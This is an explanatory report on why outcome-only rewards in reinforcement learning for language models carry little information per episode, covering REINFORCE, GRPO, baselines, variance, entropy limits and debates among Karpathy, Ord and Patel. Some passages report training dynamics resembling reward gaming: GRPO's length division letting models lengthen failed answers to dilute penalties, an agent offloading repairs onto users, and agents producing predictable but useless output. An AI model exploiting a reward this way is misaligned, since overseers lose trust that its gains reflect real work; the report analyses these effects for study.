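# Low information per episode in outcome-rewarded reinforcement learning

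## What is outcome-rewarded reinforcement learning, and what is the complaint against it?

Outcome-rewarded reinforcement learning trains an AI system by having it attempt a task from start to finish, then adjusting its behaviour using only a score for the final result. Reinforcement learning, or RL, means learning by trial and error from such scores. It predates the language models behind chatbots like ChatGPT, and around 2013 researchers were using it to teach programs to play Atari games. Its use for making language models reason took off with OpenAI's o1 model in September 2024, and nearly every large AI developer adopted it over the following year, as the programmer Simon Willison recounts in his review of 2025. It has brought large gains in mathematics and programming, but some well-placed critics find it absurdly wasteful that a model can work for an hour and receive only a single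 score as feedback.

### The stages of training

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. To write, the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. All training changes the weights so that some tokens become more likely and others less likely. The stages of training differ in where these corrections come from.

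Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, lists the training stages in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025) in the order developers added them, starting with pretraining. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of existing text, and the training program corrects every prediction. In an essay on his podcast's website, the technology interviewer Dwarkesh Patel gives the example of an untrained model that reads "The sky is" and gives "blue" a probability of 0.001%. The correction is based on the right word, so it immediately strengthens whatever in the network pointed towards "blue". If the model had to guess words and were told only "wrong" each time, it might need about as many guesses as there are tokens in its vocabulary, on the order of 100,000.

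A pretrained model continues text and does little else. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to answer questions by having it imitate example answers token by token. This works the same way as pretraining, but on a smaller and more carefully chosen body of text. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy told Patel how much it surprised him, when OpenAI described InstructGPT in 2022, that a few rounds of training on text that looked like conversation could make an autocomplete program conversational while keeping its knowledge from pretraining. The method is limited because somebody has to write the answers, and the model learns to do what that person did.

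Reinforcement learning from human feedback followed. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. Nathan Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, still go through large amounts of this training.

This report concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a stage of training in which the reward comes from an automatic check, such as an answer key or a set of software tests. Karpathy describes it as the major new stage of 2025, and as so productive for its cost that developers gave it computing power they had meant for pretraining. He says models stayed about the same size that year while reinforcement learning runs grew much longer. Sebastian Raschka similarly writes in *The State Of LLMs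 2025* that essentially every major developer released a reasoning model after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. Raschka adds that pretraining remains the foundation for everything else.

Pretraining needs to come before reinforcement learning, as Karpathy learned in OpenAI's early years. He worked on an agent that was meant to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse but had no language model underneath it. An agent that presses keys at random almost never completes a task, so it almost never earns a reward and has almost nothing to learn from. Today's computer-using agents start from a pretrained model that already succeeds some of the time.

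### A maths problem and a software task

*Lecture 5* of Lambert's RLHF Book course gives a small example in which a model must add up the prime numbers below 20. The model first writes out its working, in which it tests numbers in turn, lists the primes, and adds them one at a time (2 + 3 = 5, 5 + 5 = 10, and so on up to 58 + 19 = 77). It then answers 77. A short program extracts the answer, compares it with the key and gives a reward of 1. A wrong answer would get no reward.

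The whole attempt, from the question to the final answer, is an episode, also called a rollout or trajectory. The reward of 1 is an outcome reward because it depends only on the result.

Now suppose the model had first counted 9 as a prime, noticed that 9 is 3 times 3, removed it, and still arrived at 77. The reward would again be 1, and training would make the mistake more likely along with the correct steps. Or suppose it had listed the primes correctly, done five additions correctly, then written 41 + 17 = 57 and finished with 76. The correct list and the error would both receive a reward of 0. Working out which of many decisions caused a result is called the credit assignment problem, and a single score for the whole episode leaves it almost entirely unsolved.

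Low information per episode hardly matters in a problem this short, because a model can try again many times, but harder tasks take far longer episodes. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's first R1 model used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The May 2025 version used about 23,000. Ord guesses that software and research tasks that take a skilled person an hour and a half require something like a million generated tokens. He has to guess because the large AI companies do not usually publish the length of their training episodes.

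Software tasks of that length are now ordinary work for these systems. In an April 2026 post that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy describes OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, spending an hour coherently restructuring a whole code base. In a training episode built on such a task, the model might read dozens of files, settle on a plan, edit some code, run it, get an error, undo part of the work and try something else. At the end, a set of automated tests either passes or fails. If it fails, the cause may be a decision the model made in the first five minutes, but the result doesn't show which decision was wrong. The model can read error messages and respond to them as it works, but in the basic form of the method the weights change according to the final result alone.

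Developers accept this because the check is easy to run and hard to dispute. Karpathy describes comparing an answer with a key as a simple test of equality. Grading a partial solution takes judgement, and there is no obvious way to automate that well. In the April post, he credits the "dramatic strides" of coding agents partly to the fact that tests either pass or fail, whereas the quality of writing is much harder to score.

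### Karpathy's complaint

The best-known statement of the complaint against the method comes from Karpathy's interview with Patel, published on 17 October 2025. Patel described a woman who starts a business and learns only after ten years whether it succeeded. She gains a great deal of experience, he said, but surely not because her brain made every action of those ten years more or less likely according to the outcome. He asked what the equivalent of her learning is in machine learning.

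Karpathy explained the complaint with a maths problem. A model makes hundreds of attempts at it in parallel, and checking them against the known answer shows that, say, three are right and 97 are wrong. Training then makes every token in the successful attempts more likely, including any wrong turns, as though each had been the correct thing to do. Each attempt yields only one number, which the training program applies to everything the model wrote in that attempt. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw". He said a person would not make hundreds of attempts, and after finding a solution would review which parts had gone well and which had not. He knew of nothing in the language models of the day that did the same, though he had begun to see papers that attempted it.

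The example makes the method look a little worse than it is. Successful episodes reinforce a useless step and failed ones discourage it, so if the step is equally common in both, the two effects roughly cancel over enough episodes. Statisticians say that such a signal has high variance, meaning that it is right on average but can be badly wrong in any single case. Karpathy dismissed the term as a polite word for noise. The remaining objection is that averaging out the noise takes a great many episodes, each of which takes a lot of compute to produce.

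He also said that although reinforcement learning is terrible, "everything that we had before it is much worse". Before it, developers could only train models to imitate people. A model trained on rewards can improve without an expert's solution to copy, and it can find solutions that no person would have thought of. Two months before this remark, as The Decoder reported, he had said that he expected this kind of training to keep growing substantially, and by December he credited it with most of that year's progress.

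Others made the same argument that autumn. Ord's essay had come out eight days before the interview, and Patel published his own afterward. In late September, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had made much the same calculation in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, but he used it to support a more efficient way to train. If training provides so little information, a small add-on to the model should be enough to hold it.

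The idea is older than language models of this kind. In 2016 Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, told the field's main conference that if intelligence is a cake, "the bulk of the cake is unsupervised learning", which is learning from unlabelled data. Supervised learning was the icing and reinforcement learning the cherry, according to Synced (2019). In slides he showed soon afterwards, LeCun (2017) explained these proportions in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Predicting raw data such as video offers millions of bits per example, although LeCun noted that these are unreliable. A labelled example offers between 10 and 10,000 bits, and pure reinforcement learning offers "a few bits for some samples". LeCun added that he was not criticizing reinforcement learning, which his own laboratory was doing. In 2019 he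 replaced "unsupervised learning" in the analogy with "self-supervised learning", which includes pretraining.

### Three claims in one

Karpathy's remarks, and much of the discussion since, run together three claims that can be true or false separately:

1. The reward at the end of an episode carries very little information.
2. People learn from experience in another way, by reviewing what they did.
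3. Models therefore need another method if they are to reach human-level ability.

The claim about information is the easiest to make exact, because a plain pass or fail can deliver at most one bit. Nobody in this debate seriously disputes that limit, but its practical meaning is less clear. Ord himself warns that a limit on what a model could learn does not measure how much it does learn, and that some bits are worth more than others. Whether a task succeeded is nearly always relevant to that task, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, which a model also learns to predict in pretraining, matters to almost nobody.

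Karpathy bases his claim about people on introspection and analogy with animals. He thinks people use something like reinforcement learning mainly for physical skills, such as throwing a ball at a hoop, and hardly at all for solving problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, disagrees in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. He believes people do use it on intellectual tasks, because he predicts others and himself better when he assumes so, though he grants that people are cleverer about it than the pure method and choose their own practice material. Neither offers experimental evidence. The narrower claim that people need far less practice than models has better support. In June 2026, Patel wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that hundreds of experts contribute examples and marking schemes for each skill a model acquires, and asked readers to imagine needing millions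 of practice tasks to learn how to polish a Word file.

The claim that models need another method is the one that affects forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Karpathy defines as a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. He told Patel that language models would need perhaps three, four or five more changes of algorithm on the scale of this one. Patel went further in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). Companies were then paying for practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel argued that if a humanlike learner were close, it would learn such skills on the job, and the whole approach of training on checkable outcomes would be "doomed".

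This does not follow from the other two claims alone, because a wasteful method can still succeed if its users can pay for the waste, which is expensive here. In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, points to a second problem besides the small amount of information in the reward. In pretraining the model only has to read existing text, but in reinforcement learning it has to generate the text first, which is much more expensive per token on current hardware. Millidge wrote the essay, in July 2026, to explain why the training works so well despite these problems. Two months later he and Schulman discussed the same question on Patel's show, in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), which has a segment titled "Why is RL working so well?"

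## How does one final reward change thousands of tokens?

The training program works out a separate adjustment for every token in the episode, then multiplies all of them by the same number, which comes from the final reward. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, derived this rule for networks whose units produce partly random outputs, and named it REINFORCE. Rewritten for a language model, the change to the weights after one episode is:

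Δθ = α × (R − b) × [∇log π(y₁) + ∇log π(y₂) + … + ∇log π(y_T)]

- θ stands for the model's weights, and Δθ for the change to them.
- α is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of every change.
- R is the reward for the whole episode, here 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
- b is the baseline, roughly the reward one would expect on this problem. The difference R − b is the advantage.
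- y₁ to y_T are the T tokens of the episode. π(y₁) is the probability the model gave to the first token, and so on, each time given the question and everything already in the episode.
- ∇log π(y₁) is a list of numbers, one for each weight. Adding a little of this list to the weights makes that token more likely in that position, and subtracting a little makes it less likely.

Everything inside the square brackets describes what the model wrote. Only R − b reflects how well the attempt went, and because it is outside the brackets, it applies equally to every token. The logarithm corrects for how often the model picks each token. Without it, a token the model already favours would be pushed more overall simply because it appears more often.

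### Why it works on average

Suppose the model restates the question at the start of 60% of its attempts at a problem and starts calculating at once in the other 40%. If we ignore the baseline for now, the rule raises the tendency to restate by 0.4 units (one minus the probability of restating) after a successful attempt that restated the question, and lowers it by 0.6 after a successful attempt that didn't.

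If the model passes 25% of the time with or without restating, then 100 attempts contain on average 15 successes with restating and 10 without. The upward pushes total 15 × 0.4 = 6 and the downward ones 10 × 0.6 = 6, so they cancel. If restating raises the pass rate from 20% to 30%, the totals are 7.2 up and 4.8 down, and training makes restating more likely. If it lowers the pass rate from 30% to 20%, the totals swap and training makes restating less likely, even though each successful attempt that includes it still pushes it upward.

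REINFORCE never scores individual steps, but it can still learn which ones help. Williams proved that, on average, its updates change the weights in a direction that increases the expected reward. He also found REINFORCE generally slow, and the version with one reward at the end of an episode especially slow, because it works by "essentially spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times". Karpathy made a similar complaint 33 years later, comparing this kind of learning to sucking supervision through a straw.

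### Baselines and groups of attempts

The baseline doesn't change the average update, but it can remove a lot of noise. If 100 were added to every reward, a failure would get 100 and a pass 101. The average update would stay the same, but every attempt would produce a very large push, and only a 1% difference in size would separate passes from failures. Subtracting a baseline of about 100 fixes this. A baseline also lets failed attempts contribute to the update, whereas with rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline, they change nothing.

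*LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) shows that the average stays correct if the baseline doesn't depend on the token getting the credit or on anything that follows from it. Among such baselines, the best choice under suitable conditions is the model's expected reward on the problem, according to *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026). Williams's theory gave no way to choose between baselines, but his experiments convinced him that one that adapts to recent results could greatly speed up learning.

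Earlier methods for language models trained a second network to predict the expected reward, which takes a lot of compute. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, doesn't need this network. The model attempts the same problem several times, and GRPO uses the average reward of those attempts as the baseline.

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each failed one has 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Every token gets its attempt's advantage, so tokens in a correct attempt get +0.75 even where the model pursued an approach that didn't work, and tokens in a failed attempt get −0.25 even where the reasoning was correct.

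The original version of GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards in the group differ. The effect for a group of eight is:

| Correct attempts | Advantage if correct | Advantage if failed | After dividing: correct | After dividing: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | none | undefined |
| 1 | +0.875 | −0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +0.75 | −0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
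| 4 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | +0.125 | −0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none | undefined | none |

When all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the group average (0 or 1), so every advantage is 0. The group then doesn't change the weights, however many tokens the model wrote. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help because it is also 0, as *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) points out for groups that are all correct.

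Groups with no correct attempt are common on hard problems. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, about two thirds of its groups of eight will contain no success. At 1%, 92% will. DAPO, a training method, filters out groups that are all right or all wrong. *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR* (Suk and Duan, 2026) shows that the loss of signal is not limited to small groups. If p is the pass rate, the ideal update equals p × (1 − p) times the difference between the average push from correct attempts and the average push from failed ones. The factor p × (1 − p) is largest at a pass rate of 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%.

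### How large the noise is

Suppose a step makes no difference to the outcome, and the model takes it in half of its attempts on average. If one of the two correct attempts and three of the six failed ones contain it, the pushes add up to 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0. If both correct attempts and three failed ones happen to contain it, the total is 2 × 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = +0.75, and training encourages a useless step. Chance leaves some push, up or down, in about five out of six groups with two correct and six failed attempts.

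Detecting the effect of a useful step through this noise takes many attempts. If a step raises the pass rate from 20% to 30%, and the model again takes it half of the time, it takes about 340 attempts before the average push is twice the size of its typical error. If the step raises the pass rate by only one point, it takes about a hundred times as many. The attempts can be spread over many problems, because the same kind of step can appear in thousands of them and the evidence adds up.

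Every token adds its own random push, so this noise, or variance, grows with the length of the episode. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) derives that, under certain assumptions, this part of the variance is roughly proportional to length. Going from R1's 12,000 tokens on a competition problem to the million that Ord guessed for a software task would then multiply it by about 83. Keeping the noise the same would take about 83 times as many episodes, each 83 times as long, or nearly 7,000 times as many tokens.

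The real penalty is probably smaller, because a token that the model was almost certain to write adds almost no noise. The noise depends on how many tokens involved a real choice, and long stretches of code contain few of these. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, warns that variance also depends on the baseline and on how the tokens' contributions to the update are related, and that no universal rule predicts it from length alone.

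The group average becomes a worse baseline in long tasks, as *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) argues. Suppose a coding agent deletes a file it needs ten minutes into an hour's work. Its chance of success is now close to zero, but the baseline for everything it does afterwards is still the group's 0.25. When the episode fails, the remaining fifty minutes of perhaps sensible work get the same −0.25 as the deletion. A learned value function, which predicts the reward from an unfinished episode, could lower the baseline after the deletion, but this requires training another model.

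Another refinement credits each token only with the rewards that come after it. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) calculates that this halves the noise from rewards on average when rewards arrive throughout the episode. When the only reward comes at the end, it comes after every token, so the refinement changes nothing.

Trainers can also collect more attempts. Gong and colleagues give the error of an update (its average squared distance from the ideal one) as:

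error = c₁/B + c₂/(B × G) + c₃/(B × G × (G − 1))

Here B is the number of problems in a batch and G is the number of attempts at each. The first term comes from differences between problems, the second from the randomness of the attempts, and the third from estimating the baseline with a small group. Doubling the number of problems halves all three. But if the total number of attempts is fixed, larger groups mean fewer problems, so the first term grows and the third shrinks.

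Gong and colleagues estimated these quantities partway through training a small model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Their figures imply that the best group size was about 18. Increasing the group size from 4 to 18 would cut the error by about 16%, and about 90% of the remaining error would come from the second term, which only more attempts can reduce.

The training results fit this. Models trained with groups of 4 averaged 40.8% on ten mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.2% for groups of 16 and 44.5% for groups of 64. Groups of 32 averaged only 41.4%, which suggests that chance accounts for part of these differences. A version that adjusted the group size during training reached 45.1%.

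Noise also limits how far the weights can safely move in one step. Suk and Duan prove that performance can collapse when the step size exceeds a threshold, and that this threshold shrinks as responses get longer.

Removing all of the variance would be a mistake, though. *The Variance of Thought* (2026) observes that in a predictable environment, every difference between the results of two attempts comes from the model's own choices. The variance is therefore also evidence that those choices matter.

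### Is the method terrible or only noisy?

An update can be wrong because of noise or bias. Errors from noise vary in direction from one update to the next, so averaging over more episodes reduces them. Averaging doesn't remove bias, which pushes every update in the same direction, so more episodes only make the trainers more confident in the wrong result.

As Karpathy complained to Patel, training treats every step of a successful attempt as correct. Averaged over many attempts, though, it discourages harmful steps because they appear more often in failures. Karpathy's word "noise" is therefore accurate. His word "terrible" is fair for the number of episodes the method needs, but whether that number is tolerable depends on how much time and compute each episode takes.

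GRPO as DeepSeek first published it has biases, most of which come from details that trainers can change. Including an attempt's own reward in the group average is harmless, since Venkatraman and colleagues show that it only shrinks every advantage by the same factor, 7/8 for a group of eight.

Dividing by the length of the response is a more serious problem. If a failed attempt of 10,000 tokens and a failed attempt of 1,000 tokens have the same advantage, each token of the longer one gets a tenth of the penalty, so the model can reduce the per-token penalty for a wrong answer by making the response longer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) suggests that this may explain some of the growth in response length that DeepSeek saw during training. The paper's version of GRPO, Dr. GRPO, removes the division.

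Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, which changes how much each problem counts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) objects that this division inflates the advantages in lopsided groups, such as seven correct and one wrong. The table above shows that the inflation is modest in a group of eight, where the division multiplies advantages by 3 in a 7–1 group and by 2 in an even one. It can be much greater in larger groups.

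Davis and Recht proved in 2025 that GRPO with this division no longer maximizes the pass rate, according to *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026). *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that it instead maximizes 2 × arcsin(√p), where p is the pass rate. A small gain in pass rate therefore counts about five times as much near 1% as near 50%. This quantity still rises whenever the pass rate rises, so the division only changes how training trades problems off against each other and doesn't push the model towards failure on any of them.

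Updates that are right on average can still lead to the wrong behavior. Williams noted that a simple version of his rule can settle on the worse of two actions, although its average movement is always towards the better one. A run of bad luck can make the better action so rare that the learner stops trying it and can no longer compare the two. The average update also depends only on the reward. If a guess earns the reward as often as careful work does, the updates won't favor careful work on average, and more episodes won't change that.

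### Agents that stop learning to ask

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured a failure of this second kind in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*. They trained agents on tasks that can't be solved from the opening message, so the agents had to ask questions and use the answers. The agents received a reward only at the end.

In one task, preference estimation, the agent repeatedly asks a simulated user to choose between two items and tries to work out how much the user cares about each attribute, such as price. In MediQ, a medical task, it questions a simulated patient and picks a diagnosis. In other tasks, it looks for faults in a user's equipment or handles customer service for a telephone company.

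The researchers measured how well the agent asked questions separately from how well it used the answers. For the preference task, they counted a question as informative if each item was better than the other on at least one of the attributes being compared, since otherwise the answer is obvious in advance. For MediQ, they counted the new clinical facts that each question brought out. To measure how well the agent used the answers, they tracked whether its estimate moved closer to the user's true preferences or, for MediQ, whether its confidence in the right diagnosis grew relative to the best alternative.

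The reward rose during training on both tasks, but the agents got only slightly better at using answers. Their questions became no more informative and sometimes got worse.

In a further test on MediQ, the researchers replaced every answer from the patient with "Unknown". This cut the agent's score from 41.25 to 30.50 before training and from 61.00 to 55.50 after training. The trained agent scored higher without answers than the untrained agent did with them. Training raised the score without answers by 25 points and the ordinary score by about 20, so most of the improvement came from guessing better from the patient's opening description. The agent also stuck to its first judgement more consistently, with a measure of this rising from 78.7 to 92.8.

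Zou and colleagues attribute this to a deadlock between asking good questions and using the answers, in which each skill needs the other before the final reward can improve it. A good question raises the chance of success only if the agent uses the answer. If it doesn't, the question is a neutral step, like restating the problem, and its updates cancel as they should. An agent that asks poor questions, in turn, gets few useful answers to practise on.

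To check the first half of the explanation, the researchers kept the agent's questions the same but gave the answers to a stronger model, or to a fixed rule for updating the estimate. Informative questions then correlated much more strongly with high rewards. The agent's poor use of the answers had hidden how useful its questions were.

Attempting each problem several times does not necessarily help. The researchers found the same deadlock with GRPO and with a related method, GSPO. Information about individual steps did help. They kept the final reward unchanged, but raised the advantage of questions that brought out something new and lowered it for questions that did not. They also raised the advantage for good use of the answers and lowered it for bad use. With one model, the score rose from 18.3 to 80.3 on a version of the preference task and from 50.5 to 61.3 on MediQ. Across their main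 comparisons, the change helped in 27 of 28 cases.

The models were small, with 7 or 8 billion weights in the main experiments, and other programs simulated most of the users. The theory also implies that the deadlock weakens as the agent gets better at using answers, so a much stronger model may never enter it. The study doesn't show how often the deadlock affects the largest systems.

Something similar did happen in a more realistic customer-service test, where a larger model, with 14 billion weights, could either repair a fault with its own tools or talk the user through the repair. When trained on the final reward alone, the model relied more and more on the user, because that was the easiest way to get some early successes, and used its own tools less. After 70 rounds of training, its average reward was 0.20, compared with 0.50 for an agent that also got credit for useful individual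 steps.

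## How much information can one episode deliver?

A pass-or-fail reward delivers at most one bit per episode on average, and less than that unless the model passes about half the time. Less likely results provide more information. Learning that an event with probability q has happened provides −log₂ q bits, so heads on a fair coin provides 1 bit and an event with a one-in-eight chance provides 3.

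Suppose a model passes a task with probability p. A pass provides −log₂ p bits, and a failure provides −log₂(1 − p). Weighting each by how often it happens gives the average information per episode, which information theorists call the binary entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Pass rate | Bits from a pass | Bits from a failure | Average bits per episode | Episodes per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
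| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 25% | 2.00 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 3.32 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 3% | 5.06 | 0.044 | 0.19 | 5.1 |
| 1% | 6.64 | 0.014 | 0.08 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 0.0014 | 0.01 | 88 |

This is a ceiling because no training rule can extract more information from the rewards than they contain. Schulman's estimate for a whole training run starts from the same limit of one bit per attempt. The formula gives the same average for a 99% success rate as for 1%, so a nearly reliable model also learns little from each episode. Toby Ord, in his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, notes that this could be a problem when training models for the many practical uses that require more than 99% reliability.

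In Karpathy's example on the Dwarkesh Podcast, three of a hundred attempts at a maths problem succeed. At a pass rate of 3%, the three passes provide about 15 bits and the 97 failures about 4, so the batch provides about 19.

Even that is an overestimate for a problem with a single correct answer. Attempts that end in the same answer get the same reward, so the second one adds no information. If the hundred attempts produced 20 different answers, either one of the 20 is correct or none is. That makes 21 possibilities, so the hundred rewards together provide at most log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits. This is less of a problem for software tasks, because two attempts rarely produce the same program.

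Trainers can get more from each episode by choosing problems of suitable difficulty. *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (2025) shows that the average size of GRPO's advantage peaks at a pass rate of 50%. *SPEED-RL* (2025) finds that at pass rates near 0% and 100%, noise dominates the update, so further attempts are nearly useless. In *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025), prioritising problems on which the model's results varied most made training about three times faster and improved the final model. These results fit the entropy formula, but they don't show that it is the cause, because the factor p × (1 − p) in the ideal update also peaks at 50% and would favour the same problems.

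### Ord's comparison with pretraining

Ord compares this ceiling with the information in ordinary text. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits. Accounting for how common each token is reduces this to about 11. Once pretraining is well underway, the model can also use the preceding text, and Ord estimates that the next token then provides about 3 bits.

Ord checks this estimate against GPT-4. By his figures, the model has about 10¹² weights, which can hold about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and it trained on about 10¹³ tokens, so it has room for about 3 bits per token. The close match surprised him, and he guesses that the waste in learning from text happens to equal the waste in storing what was learned. The check is loose. It allows about 30 bits per weight, but developers commonly store weights in 16 bits, which would halve the result. It also measures how much the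 weights could hold, not how much they do hold.

For long reasoning, Ord assumes episodes of more than 10,000 tokens, which gives less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For long agent tasks, he guesses a million tokens, which gives less than 1 bit per million. He bases that guess on tests by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities. METR let OpenAI's o3 model read and write about 16 million tokens per task, and o3 succeeded half the time on the hour-and-a-half tasks.

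Pretraining provides at least 30,000 times as much information per token as long reasoning episodes and 3 million times as much as long agent episodes. Ord rounds the second figure down to a million.

His caveat that a ceiling does not measure actual learning applies to both sides of the comparison. Much of the 3 bits in a pretraining token may be impossible to learn. Patel gives the example "Bob's favorite color is". The model can't reliably predict the next word, and training will push it towards that word even though it gives no information about other Bobs. As pretraining continues, a larger share of the remaining surprisal is of this kind.

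Even if 99% of the information in text were useless, pretraining would still offer 300 times as much per token as long reasoning and 30,000 times as much as long agent tasks. Ord calculates that pretraining would fall below the ceiling for agent tasks only if a model learned less than 1 bit from every million tokens of text, which would leave it with less than 1 bit for every 100,000 weights.

None of this says how fast performance improves as developers spend more on reinforcement learning, which Ord measures separately in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*

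### Patel's two factors

Patel, writing on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, separates two sources of inefficiency that are easy to confuse:

bits per unit of compute = samples per unit of compute × bits per sample

A sample is one token in pretraining and one episode in reinforcement learning. Longer episodes give fewer samples per token, and low pass rates give less information per sample, so a model that usually fails at long tasks gets little information per token for both reasons. At a million tokens per episode and a pass rate of 1%, one bit takes about 12 million tokens.

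In pretraining, a worse model gets more information from each token. Training shows the model the correct token, which provides −log₂ p bits if the model gave it probability p. At a probability of 1 in 100,000, that is about 17 bits. If the model instead guessed a token and received only "right" or "wrong", it would get about 0.0002 bits on average.

The two curves in Patel's first graph crossed at 50%, which suggested that reinforcement learning provides more information once a model is good enough. Readers commenting on the Dwarkesh Podcast site showed that this was a mistake, because the graph compared the surprise of one particular token with an average over right and wrong guesses. One reader worked out a fair comparison for a model that gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Being told the correct answer provides 1.49 bits on average, and being told whether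 a guess was correct provides 0.91. Being told whether a guess was correct never provides more information than being told the answer, and it provides the same amount when there are two possible answers, because ruling out one identifies the other.

Patel then redrew the graph with the pass rate on a logarithmic scale, where the step from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes up as much space as the step from 1 in 10 to certainty. He argued that AI scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the compute spent on it, imply that each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes about the same amount of compute. On this scale, reinforcement learning gets close to pretraining only in a narrow range at the high end.

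Several readers objected that scaling laws describe how the error rate falls, not how the pass rate rises. If going from 90% to 99% takes as much compute as going from 0% to 90%, much more of the training compute is used at high pass rates, and the outlook is much better. Given this objection, I don't think Patel's axis holds as a general rule, but his conclusion requires only a weaker claim.

The objection is correct about the laws, but one of the readers who raised it agreed with Patel's broader point that the pass rate on hard tasks stays very low for most of training. In practice, developers avoid the lowest pass rates by pretraining first.

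### One decisive choice among a thousand

Even a reward that carries a full bit of information may do little to help the model improve. Suppose an episode involves 1,000 choices between two options, and only one of those choices affects whether the model passes. The model passes 60% of the time with the better option and 40% with the worse one. It doesn't know which choice matters, and at first it picks each option half the time.

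There are 2,000 possibilities, since any of the 1,000 choices could be the decisive one and either option could be the better one. Identifying the right possibility takes log₂ 2,000, or about 11 bits. The overall pass rate is 50%, so each reward carries one bit, but most of it reflects luck. Someone who already knew the right possibility would still have H(0.6) = 0.97 bits of uncertainty about the result, so only the remaining 0.03 bits help identify it. Collecting 11 bits at that rate takes about 380 episodes, even for a learner that remembers every episode and analyses them perfectly.

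*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes the same gap in preference labels, which record which of two answers a person prefers. Such a label can be as unpredictable as a coin toss and still contain almost no information about what the person would want after careful thought.

A reviewer who saw the mistake could identify it after one episode. The comment "Decision 417 deleted a file you needed" provides all 11 bits. The reviewer has to get this information by reading the episode and knowing what happens when a program loses a file. The result isn't enough, because the better option also fails 40% of the time. The advantage disappears if the episode contains no trace of the mistake or if the reviewer misjudges it.

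The number of choices matters less in this example than the size of the effect. With 10,000 choices, the learner would need about 490 episodes instead of 380, though each would be longer. If the decisive choice changed the pass rate only from 49% to 51%, the learner would need about 38,000 episodes.

A policy gradient can also improve the policy without identifying the decisive choice. It only has to push that choice in the right direction, and after about 100 episodes the push is on average twice the size of its typical error. By then, chance alone will have pushed about 45 of the other 999 choices at least as hard. This does no harm in the example, because those choices don't matter. But a real model uses the same weights for many purposes, so random pushes can damage its other abilities.

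### What the agent reads along the way

The count so far covers only the reward. When a model solves a maths problem without tools, it generates the rest of the episode, so the reward is the only new information from outside. An agent that runs commands also receives file listings, error messages and test results, which it could not have known beforehand.

A policy gradient uses this information only indirectly. Suppose an agent runs a program and gets an error about a missing file. The message affects what the agent writes next, and training reinforces reactions to it that are more common in successful attempts. But training adjusts only the probabilities of tokens the agent wrote, so it doesn't directly teach the agent to predict the error. If every attempt in the group fails, the messages don't change the weights.

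In *ECHO*, Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026) measured how much information this leaves unused. They trained small models to complete tasks by typing commands into a terminal, then tested how well the models predicted the terminal's responses to another model's commands. Ordinary GRPO raised the pass rate but barely improved these predictions. Before training, one model with 8 billion weights had an average prediction error of 0.29 per token on familiar tasks. If that figure uses natural logarithms, as is usual, it equals about 0.4 bits, so 1,000 tokens of terminal output would contain about 400 bits of information new to the model, compared with at most one bit in the reward.

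The researchers then added a second training signal, which trains the model to predict each token of terminal output in its own episodes and needs no extra attempts. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of difficult terminal tasks, this raised the pass rate from 2.70% with GRPO alone to 5.17% for a model with 8 billion weights, and from 5.17% to 10.79% for one with 14 billion. The gain was much smaller, from 7.64% to 7.87%, for a model that had already learned from expert examples. When the researchers gave the new signal four times its normal strength, training could collapse, and the agent then produced episodes whose output was easy to predict but useless.

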